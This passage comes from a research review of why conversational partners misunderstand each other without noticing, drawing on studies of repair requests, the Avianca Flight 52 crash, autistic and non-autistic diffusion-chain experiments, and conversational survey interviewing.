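People seem more alert to misunderstandings when their task is to get information across. Micklos and Walker (2020), in *Are people sensitive to problems in communication?*, had 44 pairs play a matching game over text chat. A director described an abstract shape and a matcher had to identify it, with the partners swapping roles over 72 trials. Matchers were less confident on trials they got wrong. They also tended to ask for repairs when there was real trouble, since directors were less confident on those trials and pairs failed on them more often than on others.

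The results support what Micklos and Walker call a degree of sensitivity. Lower average confidence does not mean that matchers spotted every error, and requests did not always fix the problem, since trials with a request still went wrong more often than trials without one. Each problem in this game also concerned a single description, so a matcher who could not find the shape knew which description to ask about. The pairs in Russell and Schober's experiment also talked about abstract shapes, but they disagreed about the purpose of the whole conversation, so no single description would have looked like the source of the problem.

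### Overestimating how well others understand

A speaker who wrongly believes that the listener has understood has no reason to check. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one meaning. "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle" is ambiguous in this way because either person could be riding. Speakers then estimated whether the listener had understood, and they thought they had been understood more often than they were.

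Knowing what a speaker means is not enough to make someone overestimate how often the listener understands. Keysar and Henly tested this by telling some overhearers the intended meaning. If speakers overestimate only because knowing that meaning stops them from hearing the other one, these overhearers should have overestimated too, but they did not do so systematically.

Keysar told the University of Chicago Chronicle that speakers continued to overestimate their success even after a warning, because they believed their intonation had made the meaning clear. He said speakers feel in control of the outcome because they are the ones acting, and compared them to people who feel that picking their own lottery numbers improves their chances. Speakers overestimated more when the sentence structure was ambiguous, as in the one about the bicycle, than when a word was ambiguous. Henly suggested that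 speakers could tell that intonation would not help listeners choose between two meanings of a word.

A later experiment qualifies this explanation. In *Listeners influence speakers' perceived communication effectiveness*, Fay, Page and Serfaty (2010) had people read ambiguous sentences to a listener or alone. Speakers overestimated their success only when a listener was there. If the feeling of control that comes with speaking were the only cause, people who spoke alone should have overestimated too. Fay and colleagues conclude that the error arises from the interaction between speaker and listener. Perhaps speakers read too much into a listener's nods and attentive expression, which Clark and Brennan count among the ordinary signs of understanding.

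Listeners can be even more overconfident than speakers. The blog post *Illusions of understanding* quotes a 2022 study by Lau and colleagues in which Chinese speakers tried to convey particular meanings of ambiguous phrases. Chinese listeners thought they had identified the right meaning 85% of the time, 41 percentage points too high. The speakers thought the listeners had understood 70% of the time, 26 points too high. Both gaps imply that the listeners were right about 44% of the time.

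Lau and colleagues then played recordings of the same speakers to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese, and gave them English versions of the phrases and their possible meanings. These listeners also overestimated how much they understood. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) reports a test of how familiarity with a language affects this overestimation. Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when they heard Spanish than when they heard Northern Jiangsu Chinese, which is distant from Italian. Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs more when they heard Northern Jiangsu Chinese than when they heard Spanish. Both groups felt more confident with the language closer to their own, and this confidence accounted for at least part of the larger error.

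The phrases in Lau and colleagues' study were ambiguous by design, so the 44% is a poor estimate of how often people misunderstand each other in ordinary conversation, where context usually helps. The useful finding is that people thought they understood more than they did. Someone asked "Did you get that?" may therefore honestly say yes when they didn't. If listeners are more overconfident when a language is closer to their own, differences within a single language, such as what two friends mean by "Monday", may be particularly easy to miss.

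### Do listeners use their partner's point of view?

Psychologists disagree about whether people miss these differences because they start from their own point of view. On the egocentric account, speakers and listeners automatically rely on what they see and know, and often fail to consider what their partner sees and knows. The listener who reaches for a roll of tape that the speaker cannot see fits this account. Craycraft and colleagues summarize a finding by Lane and Ferreira that also fits: speakers told to keep a hidden object secret were more likely to give it away, presumably because the instruction drew their attention to it. If people think like this, misunderstandings are inevitable, and many will go undetected.

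On the competing account, called audience design, people do consider a partner's perspective and their past experience with that partner. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell found in 2003 that listeners treated an ambiguous description as a sign that the speaker saw something different, and then quickly worked out what she meant from her point of view. Metzing and Brennan found, also in 2003, that listeners were slower to understand a speaker who used a new name for something the two had already named.

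Craycraft and colleagues added an experiment that compared two reasons for the same unclear instruction. Sixteen students followed recorded instructions that they believed came from a live partner. They saw two coloured shapes and had to click on the one the speaker meant. On about a fifth of the trials, the instruction fitted both shapes, such as "Click on the red shape" when both were red. The student had to guess, and then saw whether the guess was right and what had been on the speaker's screen.

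Sometimes the speaker's screen had shown different shapes, so her instruction had been clear given what she saw. At other times she had seen the same two shapes and had not said enough. Every guess on an unclear trial counted as wrong for half the students and as right for the other half. An eye tracker measured how long the students looked at the shapes and at the speaker's screen, as an estimate of their effort.

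The students were less forgiving when an unclear instruction had left them worse off and when the speaker had been careless. Someone who considered only her own point of view would have no reason to judge a careless speaker differently from one who could not have known better. But there were only sixteen students, and they could see exactly what the speaker had seen. The experiment therefore shows that people use their partner's perspective when they can see it directly, which is rarely possible in conversation.

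Schober (2004), in *Just how aligned are interlocutors' representations?*, argues that the evidence for egocentric processing is far from conclusive. In his view, the experiments behind it depend on null results (failures to find an effect) and on situations far removed from ordinary conversation. People look less egocentric in more realistic settings. Schober also criticises the compromise that people think about their partner's perspective only when they need to, because to know when that is, they would already have to know what thinking about it would tell them.

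Yet Schober, who helped run the experiment with different goals, does not conclude that partners usually understand each other, and he cites surveys in which respondents misread ordinary words without noticing. The two positions are compatible because people can only use the perspective they think their partner has. Two partners who had been told that their goals were the same could each think hard about what the other wanted and still get it wrong. Trying harder to take a partner's point of view helps when a listener has the right information but ignores it, though not much when her information is wrong.

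### Why people leave a misunderstanding unrepaired

People who notice a misunderstanding don't always repair it. *We're running out of fuel* (Elder and Beaver, 2022) proposes that three factors determine whether they will. Ignorance is how unaware people are of the misunderstanding. The cost of misalignment is how much leaving it alone would harm their goals. The cost of repair is the burden of dealing with it, including time, effort and embarrassment.

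Elder and Beaver express this in charts, but a simple inequality captures most of it. Let p be the probability that a person assigns to there being a misunderstanding, M the cost of leaving it and R the cost of repair. She has reason to speak up when

p × M > R

The reasoning is the same as in the earlier example of the two faces. If M is a thousand times R, a suspicion of more than 0.1% is enough for the person to speak up. But if she suspects nothing, p is zero, and she will stay silent however much is at stake.

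Elder and Beaver's main example of ignorance is the crash of Avianca Flight 52 on 25 January 1990. The plane had circled above New York's JFK airport for an hour and was preparing to try landing again. The captain told the first officer to tell the controllers that the plane had an emergency. The first officer confirmed the plane's heading over the radio, said they would try again and added, "We're running out of fuel." The controller answered, "Okay." When the captain asked whether he had told the controller about the emergency, the first officer said he had.

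Pilots use the fixed expressions "pan pan" for an urgent problem and "mayday" for an immediate threat to life. The crew used neither, so the controller inferred that the plane was low on fuel but not in mortal danger. His reasoning is a version of Grice's maxim of Quantity, since he could expect a pilot about to run out of fuel to use the stronger word. The first officer believed he had already reported an emergency. When the controllers told the plane to climb, he declined and politely repeated that they were running out of fuel. Later he reported that two engines had failed and asked for priority, "please". A controller finally asked whether the plane had enough fuel to reach the airport, but nobody answered, and the plane crashed on Long Island.

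Both sides wanted the plane to land safely, and asking a single question would have taken almost no effort. Elder and Beaver therefore attributed the failure to ignorance, because neither the first officer nor the controller knew how differently they understood the situation. The US National Transportation Safety Board later recommended that controllers watch for messages that might declare an emergency, even in non-standard wording. This amounts to keeping p above zero when lives are at stake.

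The first officer may have suspected, however, that the controllers had not understood him. He became more agitated as they failed to give the plane priority, and Elder and Beaver themselves describe one of his refusals as peculiarly polite. If he did suspect it, reluctance to contradict the controllers may also have played a part, but a transcript cannot show whether he was reluctant or simply unaware.

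The psychologist Herbert Clark once ordered English breakfast tea in a café. The server asked, "That was Earl Grey?" Clark said, "Right." He had noticed the mistake and could have corrected it in two words, but he took the Earl Grey. According to Elder and Beaver, correcting the server would have taken extra time and effort. It might also have embarrassed the server, by pointing out the mistake and rejecting the suggestion, or Clark, by making him look rude or partly to blame. Clark later wrote that speakers may let an error stand because it is "too trivial, disrupting, or embarrassing to correct".

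Here p is close to 1, but M is smaller than R. The server also leaves believing the order was right. If customers often do this, servers will rarely find out about their mistakes, which may help explain why people overestimate how well they understand others.

People sometimes avoid a repair because it is socially difficult, even when staying silent can be disastrous. Elder and Beaver cite the crash of JAL Cargo Flight 8054, whose Japanese crew did not correct the captain's faulty handling of the controls. Strauch attributed their silence to norms of deference that made it very hard for junior crew members to challenge a captain. Other people do not think a repair is worth the trouble because of who they are talking to. Corti and Gillespie found that people were less likely to start a repair when they knew their partner was a chatbot than when they thought it was a person.

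Leaving a difference alone can also be sensible. In a recorded group task with LEGO, one person suggested "something with some bridges", and the others agreed without asking how many bridges or what kind. They worked out the details as they built. Elder and Beaver think that nearly all conversation contains small differences like this, and that people would never get anything done if they stopped to repair each one.

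Elder and Beaver chose their examples to illustrate their framework for sorting cases. They have not measured the three factors or tested whether these predict when people speak up. They acknowledge that the costs are also partly guesswork, because a transcript doesn't show how much Clark wanted his English breakfast tea.

One of their examples does not fit the inequality, because people can know that something is wrong without knowing what it is. A customer who wanted to buy a television phoned a repair centre by mistake. The operator asked, "Seventeen inch?", probably meaning a set the customer already owned. The customer said "Okay," as if accepting an offer. After a pause, the operator asked whether it was portable. Several turns later the customer asked outright for a new television, and the operator checked whether the customer wanted to know the price of one. The customer said yes,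 and said again that they wanted to buy one. The operator then asked, "Do we wanna buy one?" The customer agreed, and the conversation continued as if the customer were selling a television.

The caller and the operator both paused, and the operator asked several clarification questions, so they clearly noticed a problem and were willing to spend time on it. But every question was about the previous remark, and neither of them ever mentioned what the business did. Varonis and Gass, who published the call in 1985, suggest that the operator would have had to revise too many assumptions to accept that somebody was trying to buy a television there, and so looked for an interpretation that fitted a repair centre better.

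## Do autistic and non-autistic partners understand each other less well?

Russell and Schober had to create the difference in goals between the partners in their study. Autistic and non-autistic people may already differ in what they expect of a conversation, so researchers can use conversations between them to test whether misunderstanding comes from a mismatch between two people or a deficit in one. Doctors diagnose autism partly by lifelong difficulties with social communication, and most research has looked for the cause of those difficulties in the autistic person.

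In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed a different explanation, which he called the double empathy problem. Each partner finds the other hard to understand, and the problem belongs to both of them. *The social self* quotes his definition, a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". The gap widens the more differently the two see the world. Milton later described a breakdown in mutual understanding "that can happen between any two people", though he thinks it more likely when they are very different.

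One such difference may be directness. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which autistic people often spoke more directly and literally, which some non-autistic people took as rude and other autistic people welcomed. Suppose a non-autistic woman asks an autistic colleague, "Do you want to read my draft?" He doesn't particularly want to, so he answers "No". She meant it as a request and expected a refusal to come with an apology, so she thinks he is annoyed with her, while he thinks he has just answered her question.

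If autistic people are worse at communicating, two autistic people should do worst together, and a mixed pair should fall somewhere between them and a non-autistic pair. If the mismatch between partners causes the trouble, the mixed pair should do worst, and two autistic people should do as well as two non-autistic people. Both explanations predict difficulty in mixed pairs, so studying only those pairs cannot show which is right.

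According to *Do you feel me?*, Milton based his proposal on his own experience, anecdotes and limited qualitative data. Not all later tests have supported it. *Do you feel me?* describes one in which non-autistic observers were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic people than in photographs of non-autistic people, as Milton would expect. But autistic observers did just as poorly with the photographs of autistic people.

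### Passing a story along a chain

*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) compared all three kinds of pair using a diffusion chain, an experimental version of the game Telephone. A researcher read the first person a story about a bear's surreal adventure. That person retold it to a second, who retold it to a third, and so on through eight people. Each person's score was the number of the story's 30 details they passed on.

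The 72 participants formed nine chains. Three chains had only autistic people, three had only non-autistic people, and three alternated between the two. Everyone knew which kind of chain they were in. People in the autistic chains passed on an average of 12.96 details and those in the non-autistic chains 12.40, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. In the mixed chains the average was only 8.92. Milton's explanation predicted this pattern.

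But much of the gap was there from the start. Every mixed chain began with a non-autistic person, and two of these three people passed on 15 details each. The first person in each of the other six chains passed on between 18 and 25. Crompton and colleagues suggest that the non-autistic tellers may have been anxious about talking to an autistic person, or may have simplified the story to help. They may also have remembered less of it.

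To allow for the mixed chains' poor start, the researchers recalculated each score as a percentage of what the first person in that chain had passed on. The mixed chains still scored lowest, at 52%, against 59% for the non-autistic chains and 64% for the autistic ones. Crompton and colleagues also say the mixed chains lost details faster, but their regression on the original scores implies the opposite, with the mixed chains about 5.5 details behind the non-autistic chains at the first person and only 1.5 behind at the eighth.

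The effective sample was also smaller than 72 people. The conclusion about mixed pairs rests on three chains, and the eight scores within each chain are not independent, because once someone drops a detail, the people further down the chain never hear it.

### The replication

The 2025 study by Crompton and colleagues was a much larger attempt to repeat the result. It was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers had any data. They tested 311 people, 154 of them autistic, in 54 chains at universities in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. Most chains had six people. Half of the mixed chains began with an autistic person, and about a third of participants did not learn who in their chain was autistic. Each chain passed on a surreal story and a factual text about an obscure scientific subject, each containing 30 details.

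This time the mixed chains did not do reliably worse than the others on either passage. The researchers measured the evidence against a difference with a Bayes factor, which is the ratio of how well two statistical models predict the data. A simpler model that ignored the type of chain predicted the results better than one that included it, by a factor of 7.91 for the story and 125 for the factual text. Someone who considered the two models equally likely beforehand should now give the simpler one a probability of about 89% for the story and 99% for the factual text.

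Only one result in the study points against the claim that autistic people share information with each other as well as non-autistic people do. Autistic chains lost details of the story faster than non-autistic chains did, with an estimated extra loss of about three details by the sixth person. This may well be due to chance, because nobody had predicted it, it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and the researchers reported nothing similar for the factual text.

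Crompton and colleagues think one likely reason the new results conflict with those from 2020 is that the new participants varied more in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ. These differences might have affected the conversations enough to hide any effect of autism. The new participants were also younger, averaging about 28 instead of 37, and younger autistic people may do more masking (hiding autistic traits to fit in). Masking, which the study did not measure, could have helped them get information across to non-autistic partners.

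The researchers also used a new story, and the first person in each chain watched a video of a man telling it instead of hearing it from a researcher in the room. Crompton and colleagues see no reason these changes would have helped mixed chains more than the others. The people scoring the videos knew which chains were mixed, but any bias would more likely have produced the predicted result than removed it.

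Chance alone may explain the conflicting results. The 2020 study had only three mixed chains, so two forgetful or overcautious first tellers could have produced much of the gap. The replication had eighteen, so its evidence should count for much more.

A visual version of the task produced no gap either. In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) had people show each other how to twist a puzzle toy made of 24 wedges into the shape of a dog. The number of correctly placed wedges did not differ reliably between the three types of chain, and mixed chains scored slightly higher than non-autistic ones. Wilks and colleagues suggest that a task with less language might protect mixed pairs from differences in how they talk. But mixed chains had no reliable disadvantage with the spoken passages in the replication, so there was no language-related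 disadvantage for the visual task to remove.

The puzzle result is not independent of the replication, because the two studies almost certainly tested the same people. Wilks and colleagues tested 310 people at the same three universities and over the same period as the replication, and their 154 autistic participants had exactly the same average age as those in the replication.

### Rapport

The diffusion-chain studies also measured rapport, which is how easy, friendly and comfortable partners find an interaction, because people can understand everything a partner says and still dislike the conversation. Participants rated the interaction from 0 to 100 for ease, enjoyment, success, friendliness and awkwardness (reverse-scored), giving a total out of 500. The total partly reflects whether people thought they had communicated well, because it includes the success rating.

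The table shows how far the ratings fell below those of non-autistic people talking to each other. The 2020 figures come from *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions* (Rifai, Fletcher-Watson and colleagues, 2022), which averaged the two partners' ratings and left out the last pair in each chain and a few outliers.

| Ratings | Autistic pairs or chains | Mixed pairs or chains |
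|---|---|---|
| 2020, average of both partners | 30 lower | 72 lower |
| 2025, person telling | 33 lower | 36 lower |
| 2025, person listening | 21 lower | 22 lower |

In the 2020 study, mixed pairs reported significantly lower rapport than both kinds of matched pair. The 30-point difference between the two kinds of matched pair was not significant. In the 2025 study, storytellers gave significantly lower ratings in both autistic and mixed chains than in non-autistic ones. For listeners, the difference was significant for mixed chains (p = 0.04) but not quite for autistic chains (p = 0.06).

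Crompton and colleagues conclude from the listeners' ratings that autistic and non-autistic people each preferred learning from someone in their own group. The ratings do not support this for autistic people, because the autistic and mixed chains were less than two points apart. Autistic pairs trailed non-autistic pairs by a similar amount in both studies. Milton's explanation predicts an extra drop in mixed pairs, which appeared only in the 2020 study.

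Knowing about a partner's diagnosis seemed to help a little. In the replication, listeners who had been told gave ratings 19.8 points higher than those who had not (p = 0.04). For tellers, the difference was 17.8 points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.054).

These are averages over all three types of chain, and a smaller study found that the effect may depend on the type of pair. Efthimiou, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic status influences rapport and communicative behaviours in dyadic interactions*, recorded 54 pairs in five-minute conversations. Autistic pairs who knew about each other's diagnosis reported rapport 91 points higher than those who did not, while mixed pairs who knew reported rapport 81 points lower. If both effects are real, disclosure could improve rapport between two autistic strangers and reduce it in a mixed pair. But this was an exploratory analysis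 of small groups, and in the replication, more complex models that allowed effects to combine in this way fitted only marginally better.

Efthimiou and colleagues also found that autistic people reported lower rapport whether or not their partner was autistic. Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) found something closer to Milton's prediction in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, which had groups of four build a tower together. Groups of autistic people found the task more enjoyable and friendly than mixed groups did. Autistic people reported lower rapport when they worked with non-autistic people, while non-autistic people's ratings stayed much the same, so a mismatch may reduce rapport mainly for the autistic partner.

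*All the workplace is a stage* (2026) argues that people go on judging conversations by non-autistic norms even when everyone in the conversation is autistic, and that the effort of meeting those norms can spoil the interaction. This, rather than a deficit, could explain the lower rapport among autistic people in the 2025 ratings, though the researchers who collected those ratings did not measure what standards their participants had in mind.

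### What partners and observers can see

Rifai and colleagues checked the 2020 videos for visible signs of rapport. They measured how much of the time partners looked at each other's faces and how often the listener nodded or said something like "mmhmm". Non-autistic pairs looked at each other 19% of the time, compared with 8% for mixed pairs and 11% for autistic pairs. Listeners gave 13.6 of these signals a minute in non-autistic pairs, 8.8 in mixed pairs and 7.5 in autistic pairs.

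Autistic pairs gave the fewest signals but reported more rapport than mixed pairs. A speaker who relies on such signals as evidence of understanding may think a quiet autistic listener is lost or bored, while another autistic speaker may not expect them. The videos are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The only significant link between signals and rapport was in non-autistic pairs, where more mutual gaze went with higher ratings. A researcher had to judge from the videos where people were looking.

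Outside observers do not clearly rate mixed conversations as the worst either. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) showed 102 non-autistic students recordings of strangers getting to know each other, without telling them who was autistic. On a scale from 1 to 8, the students rated the smoothness of non-autistic pairs at 5.13, autistic pairs at 4.72 and mixed pairs at 4.60. They also enjoyed watching the mixed pairs least. On both measures, non-autistic pairs scored reliably higher than mixed pairs, but autistic pairs did not differ reliably from either. The study did not test what the partners had understood, so the students may have been reacting to unfamiliar behaviour rather than misunderstanding.

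Silences are just as hard to interpret. *Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations* (Poursoroush, Buder and Jameson, 2026) found that mixed pairs left gaps of about 1.03 seconds between turns, roughly a tenth of a second longer than matched pairs did. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts*, however, found longer silences between autistic speakers, and warns against treating a difference in behaviour as a difficulty in communicating. The results of Poursoroush and colleagues support that warning, because their pairs' turn-taking mostly did not predict how accurately or quickly they completed the task.

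### What retelling a story leaves out

A diffusion chain task counts the details that people pass on, but someone can pass on a sentence correctly without knowing what the speaker meant by it. The visitor's friend could have repeated "just till Monday" word for word and scored full marks, while still expecting him to leave the next day.

The story also gave different expectations little chance to matter, because the researchers made it hard to predict and kept social content out of it. Both partners knew they were there to pass on a story, so neither had to work out whether a question was really a request or whether "No" was rude. A lost detail doesn't necessarily show a misunderstanding either, since the listener may have forgotten it or never heard it. Crompton and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are more interactive and that their task may have missed difficulties people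 have elsewhere. All the participants communicated in speech, and as a group they had above-average IQs, so the results may not apply to other autistic people.

The replication is therefore good evidence that mixed pairs can pass on explicit information about as well as matched pairs. It is much weaker evidence about how well they understand hints, tone or what people leave unsaid, where we would expect most misunderstandings if Milton's explanation is right.

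Some tasks come closer to testing this because partners have to agree on what a description refers to. Poursoroush and colleagues had one partner describe a tangram figure and the other pick it out of four, but they concentrated on timing. *Communication Efficiency in Autism is Unaffected by Neurotype Match* reports that, in a similar task, autistic people communicated no more efficiently with autistic partners than with non-autistic ones. This is also evidence against the mismatch explanation, though agreeing on a name for a picture still involves few social conventions.

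Critics argue that the explanation is too vague to test well. Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, call it poorly conceptualised and say that researchers confuse it with many other ideas. The studies here partly support this criticism, since researchers have used retention of details, enjoyment and recognition of facial expressions as evidence for or against the same thesis, and a person could score high on one of these measures and low on another. Bollen and van Grunsven, in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that autism research urgently needs an alternative to its mainstream approach. That is a reason to develop the idea, but it does not offset the replication's failure to find a difference.

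Autistic people have described problems that the chains did not test. In *Dropping the mask*, autistic adults said they had trouble understanding what non-autistic people expected of them, and that non-autistic people had trouble understanding them. One woman said she could tell a partner when she didn't get a joke or when a facial expression made no sense to her. Others asked non-autistic people to say outright what they thought and meant, and to be patient when someone asked them to explain. We can't tell from these accounts how often these misunderstandings happen or whether autistic partners would have understood each other better.

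## What closes the gap between human partners?

The two remedies that autistic adults asked for, plainer speech and patience with questions, could help any partners with different expectations. Researchers have tested versions of both, and have also altered messages between partners to see what happens when one seems to be having more trouble than they really are.

### Repair in ordinary talk

Listeners often ask for repairs. Dingemanse and colleagues searched 48.5 hours of casual talk between friends and relatives in 12 languages, one of them a sign language. They found 2,053 cases in which a listener started a repair, or about one every 1.4 minutes. In 95% of cases, the repair began within about four minutes of the last one.

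In every language, nearly all the requests took one of the three forms described earlier, which run from an open "Huh?" to a proposed meaning. An open request takes the listener the least effort, averaging fewer than four characters when written out, compared with 13 for a proposed meaning. Yet listeners tended to be as specific as they could, even though always saying "Huh?" would have been easier for them. When nothing had interfered with the speaker's turn, the estimated chance of an open request was 39%. It rose to 78% if there had been noise and to 76% if the listener had been busy with something else. If an open request didn't solve the problem, the next attempt was usually more specific.

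A specific question is easier for the speaker to answer, because a "yes" or a single name may be enough. On average, the question and the answer together were only about as long as the turn they repaired. The speaker still has to answer, though, and *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) reports that Reddit users often start repairs that nobody completes.

The 1.4-minute figure measures how often listeners notice trouble, including words they failed to hear. It excludes misunderstandings they didn't notice.

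### Survey questions with a right answer

To tell whether an explanation closes a gap, researchers need to know what each partner meant. Survey interviews help because the designers of official surveys write down what their terms include. For example, one US government survey has a question about household furniture purchases, and its definition of furniture includes tables and desks but excludes lamps. Someone who has bought a floor lamp can therefore answer incorrectly despite knowing every word in the question.

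In *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004), 55 professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned 109 people in a laboratory and asked them 12 questions from government surveys about jobs, housing and purchases. Respondents answered about fictional people, using receipts, floor plans and job descriptions that the interviewers could not see. The researchers wrote these scenarios to fit the official definitions, so they knew the right answer to every question.

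Each respondent had six typical cases and six atypical ones. For the furniture question, the typical case was a receipt for a $149.99 end table, and the atypical case was the same receipt with a floor lamp instead. Another question was whether Pat had more than one job. Pat babysat for one family all week in the typical case, and for different families on different days in the atypical one. The definition counts both as one job, because babysitters often have several employers.

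All the interviewers spent about an hour learning the definitions and read the questions as written. In a strict interview, respondents have to interpret the words alone. If a respondent asks what "furniture" means, the interviewer can only repeat the question or say something like "whatever it means to you". In a conversational interview, she can explain the definition in her own words if the respondent asks or if she thinks he needs it. Three other versions gave interviewers part of this freedom.

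The table shows the median length of each version and the accuracy figures that Conrad and Schober, in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, give for the atypical cases. In the typical cases, respondents almost always answered correctly in every version.

| When the interviewer could explain | Wording | Correct in atypical cases | Median length (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
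| Never (strict) | None | 28% | 3.4 |
| Only on request | Official | 59% | 7.8 |
| Only on request | Her own | 55% | 7.4 |
| On request or unasked | Official | 66% | 7.6 |
| On request or unasked (conversational) | Her own | 87% | 11.5 |

When interviewers explained terms without being asked, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points if they had to read out the official wording and by 32 points if they could use their own. Using their own words made no such difference when they had to wait for a request. Official definitions are long, and hearing them read aloud may make the relevant part hard to pick out. One respondent asked what "part-time" meant, listened to a long passage about what counts as a job, and replied, "Now what was your question again?" Across all the versions, interviewers gave only irrelevant parts of a definition in 46 atypical cases. Respondents got 15 of those right, hardly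 better than with no explanation.

Schober and colleagues calculate that accuracy in the atypical cases rose by about 7 percentage points for each extra minute of interviewing. That estimate rests on five averages. The three middle versions of the interview took almost the same time, but their accuracy ranged from 55% to 66%, so how interviewers use the time also matters. Conversational interviewers spent a lot of it on the typical cases, which needed no discussion. They and their respondents used more than four times as many words on these cases as people in strict interviews did.

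The researchers ran the strict and conversational versions in 1996 and the three intermediate versions in 1998, with similar people at the same telephone centre. The 59-point difference between the first two is therefore more reliable than comparisons with the intermediate versions.

In a second study, 11 other interviewers worked as they normally did. Their respondents were right in 98% of typical cases but only 36% of atypical ones. These interviewers departed from the strict rules on about a fifth of the questions, usually by asking their own follow-up question. When they did so in atypical cases, accuracy was 79%. They chose when to depart from the rules, so part of that improvement may be due to which cases they picked.

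### Why people don't ask

In the four versions that allowed explanations, respondents asked for one on 47% of the atypical questions and 16% of the typical ones. They evidently had some sense of when they needed help, but they still didn't ask on more than half of the atypical questions. They may not have suspected a problem, or they may have found it tiring or embarrassing to ask what an ordinary word meant.

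Conrad and Schober separated these explanations by putting the same questions on a computer, where respondents could click on a term to read its definition. Clicking takes almost no effort, and there is no interviewer who might think them ignorant. Respondents told that they might need the definitions to answer correctly clicked in 83% of atypical cases, compared with 23% for those told only that definitions were available. Clicking was equally easy for both groups, so most of the second group apparently saw no reason to check what "furniture" meant.

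The warning made people suspicious of every word and did not help them recognise which cases were doubtful. Conrad and Schober report in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* that people who received it clicked about as often in typical cases as in atypical ones.

These results fit the earlier inequality, in which people speak up when p × M > R. The computer reduced R, the effort of repair, but that did little until the warning raised p, the suspected chance of a misunderstanding. Another experiment changed M, the harm from leaving a misunderstanding unresolved. Some participants said how many bedrooms a home had, as in a survey, while others looked up its rent in a table of rents by number of bedrooms. In the atypical version, the occupants were using a den as a bedroom. Misunderstanding "bedroom" would give someone the wrong rent but wouldn't affect a survey respondent. Participants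 looking up rents checked definitions in 48% of atypical cases, compared with 23% for those answering the survey.

A small hint can also make people doubt that they understand a question. In one experiment, some respondents saw the question "How many people live in this house?" with an added sentence saying that live-in servants count. When the sentence was irrelevant to their scenario, it raised the share who clicked for the full definition from 25% to 43%, presumably because it suggested that "live in" was less simple than it looked. When the sentence was relevant, only 21% clicked, perhaps because it had already answered their question.

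Respondents who don't ask for help may still show that they need it. In telephone interviews, those dealing with atypical cases paused longer, said "um" more often and restarted sentences. They were also more likely to describe their situation, as in "I bought a floor lamp", instead of answering yes or no. Ehlen found that respondents gained most from an unrequested definition when they answered either very slowly or very quickly. A slow answer suggests confusion, and a quick one may come from someone who is confidently wrong.

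Partners do not necessarily act on such signs. In face-to-face interviews in the Netherlands, respondents looked away from a conversational interviewer 28% of the time while giving answers they later changed, and 15% of the time while giving answers they kept. The interviewers usually glanced at respondents at some point while they were looking away, but offered no more explanations than otherwise. Nobody had told the interviewers to treat looking away as a sign of doubt.

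### Answers about people's own lives

Half the laboratory cases were deliberately atypical, and real life may be simpler. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, had interviewers call 227 people from a US national sample twice, about a week apart, and ask the same ten questions about their own homes and purchases. The first interview was strict for everyone. The second was strict for 118 people and conversational for 109.

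The researchers could not check directly whether these answers were correct, so they used two indirect measures. The first was the share of answers that changed between interviews, which was 11% when the second interview was strict (normal for repeated surveys) and 22% when it was conversational. For the second measure, they asked people who answered "yes" to list what they had bought. In the first interview, 57% of the listed purchases fitted the official definitions. In the second, 57% still did in strict interviews, compared with 95% in conversational ones.

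One respondent said that five people lived in the home, then mentioned a sister at college. The strict interviewer let the respondent decide whether to count her, and the answer stayed at five. A week later, a conversational interviewer explained that the survey does not count people away at school, and the respondent changed the answer to four.

Respondents almost never asked for such help. In the transcribed interviews, conversational interviewers explained the meaning of 143 questions, but respondents had asked them to in only six cases. On 73 questions, the interviewer explained a term right after reading the question, before the respondent spoke.

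These conversational interviewers also told people at the start that official definitions might differ from their own, and encouraged them to ask, so the study cannot separate the effect of this warning from that of the explanations. But since respondents rarely asked, the explanations probably accounted for most of the effect.

The conversational interviews took a median of nine minutes instead of five, and 108 of the 143 interventions did not change the answer. The extra four minutes led to about one more changed answer per interview. In the laboratory, eight extra minutes led to about three and a half more correct answers, or one every 2.3 minutes. Explaining everything takes more time per correction when atypical cases are rarer.

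Many differences in meaning also do no harm. In a study by Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad, 125 New Yorkers answered survey questions about smoking and then chose among possible meanings for the terms. Their understanding differed from the survey designers' on at least one point 59% of the time, but they gave unreliable answers in only 45% of those cases. Someone who has never smoked anything will give the same answer however they define a cigarette. Still, when the survey asked whether people had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, such differences put 10% of them in the wrong category. Some had counted cigars or marijuana, and others had left out cigarettes they had not bought themselves.

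Better wording could prevent some misunderstandings without any conversation, when most people make the same mistake and the designer knows what it is. In the household survey, 130 of the 139 misunderstandings about moving expenses arose because people had counted their own travel costs or moves they had made without professional movers. Conrad and Schober suggest asking about "professional moving, not including your own transportation costs". But respondents misunderstood 23 of the 26 parts of the definition of furniture, and a question that covered all of them would be unreadable.

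### Does it matter who explains?

Survey organisations have good reason to set strict rules, because if every interviewer explains a question differently, the answers will depend partly on who asked. Even a small effect of this kind makes the survey's average less precise. Suppose each interviewer talks to 50 people, and answers given to the same interviewer have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of the average is 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49 times what it would be without that correlation, as if the survey had lost a third of its respondents.

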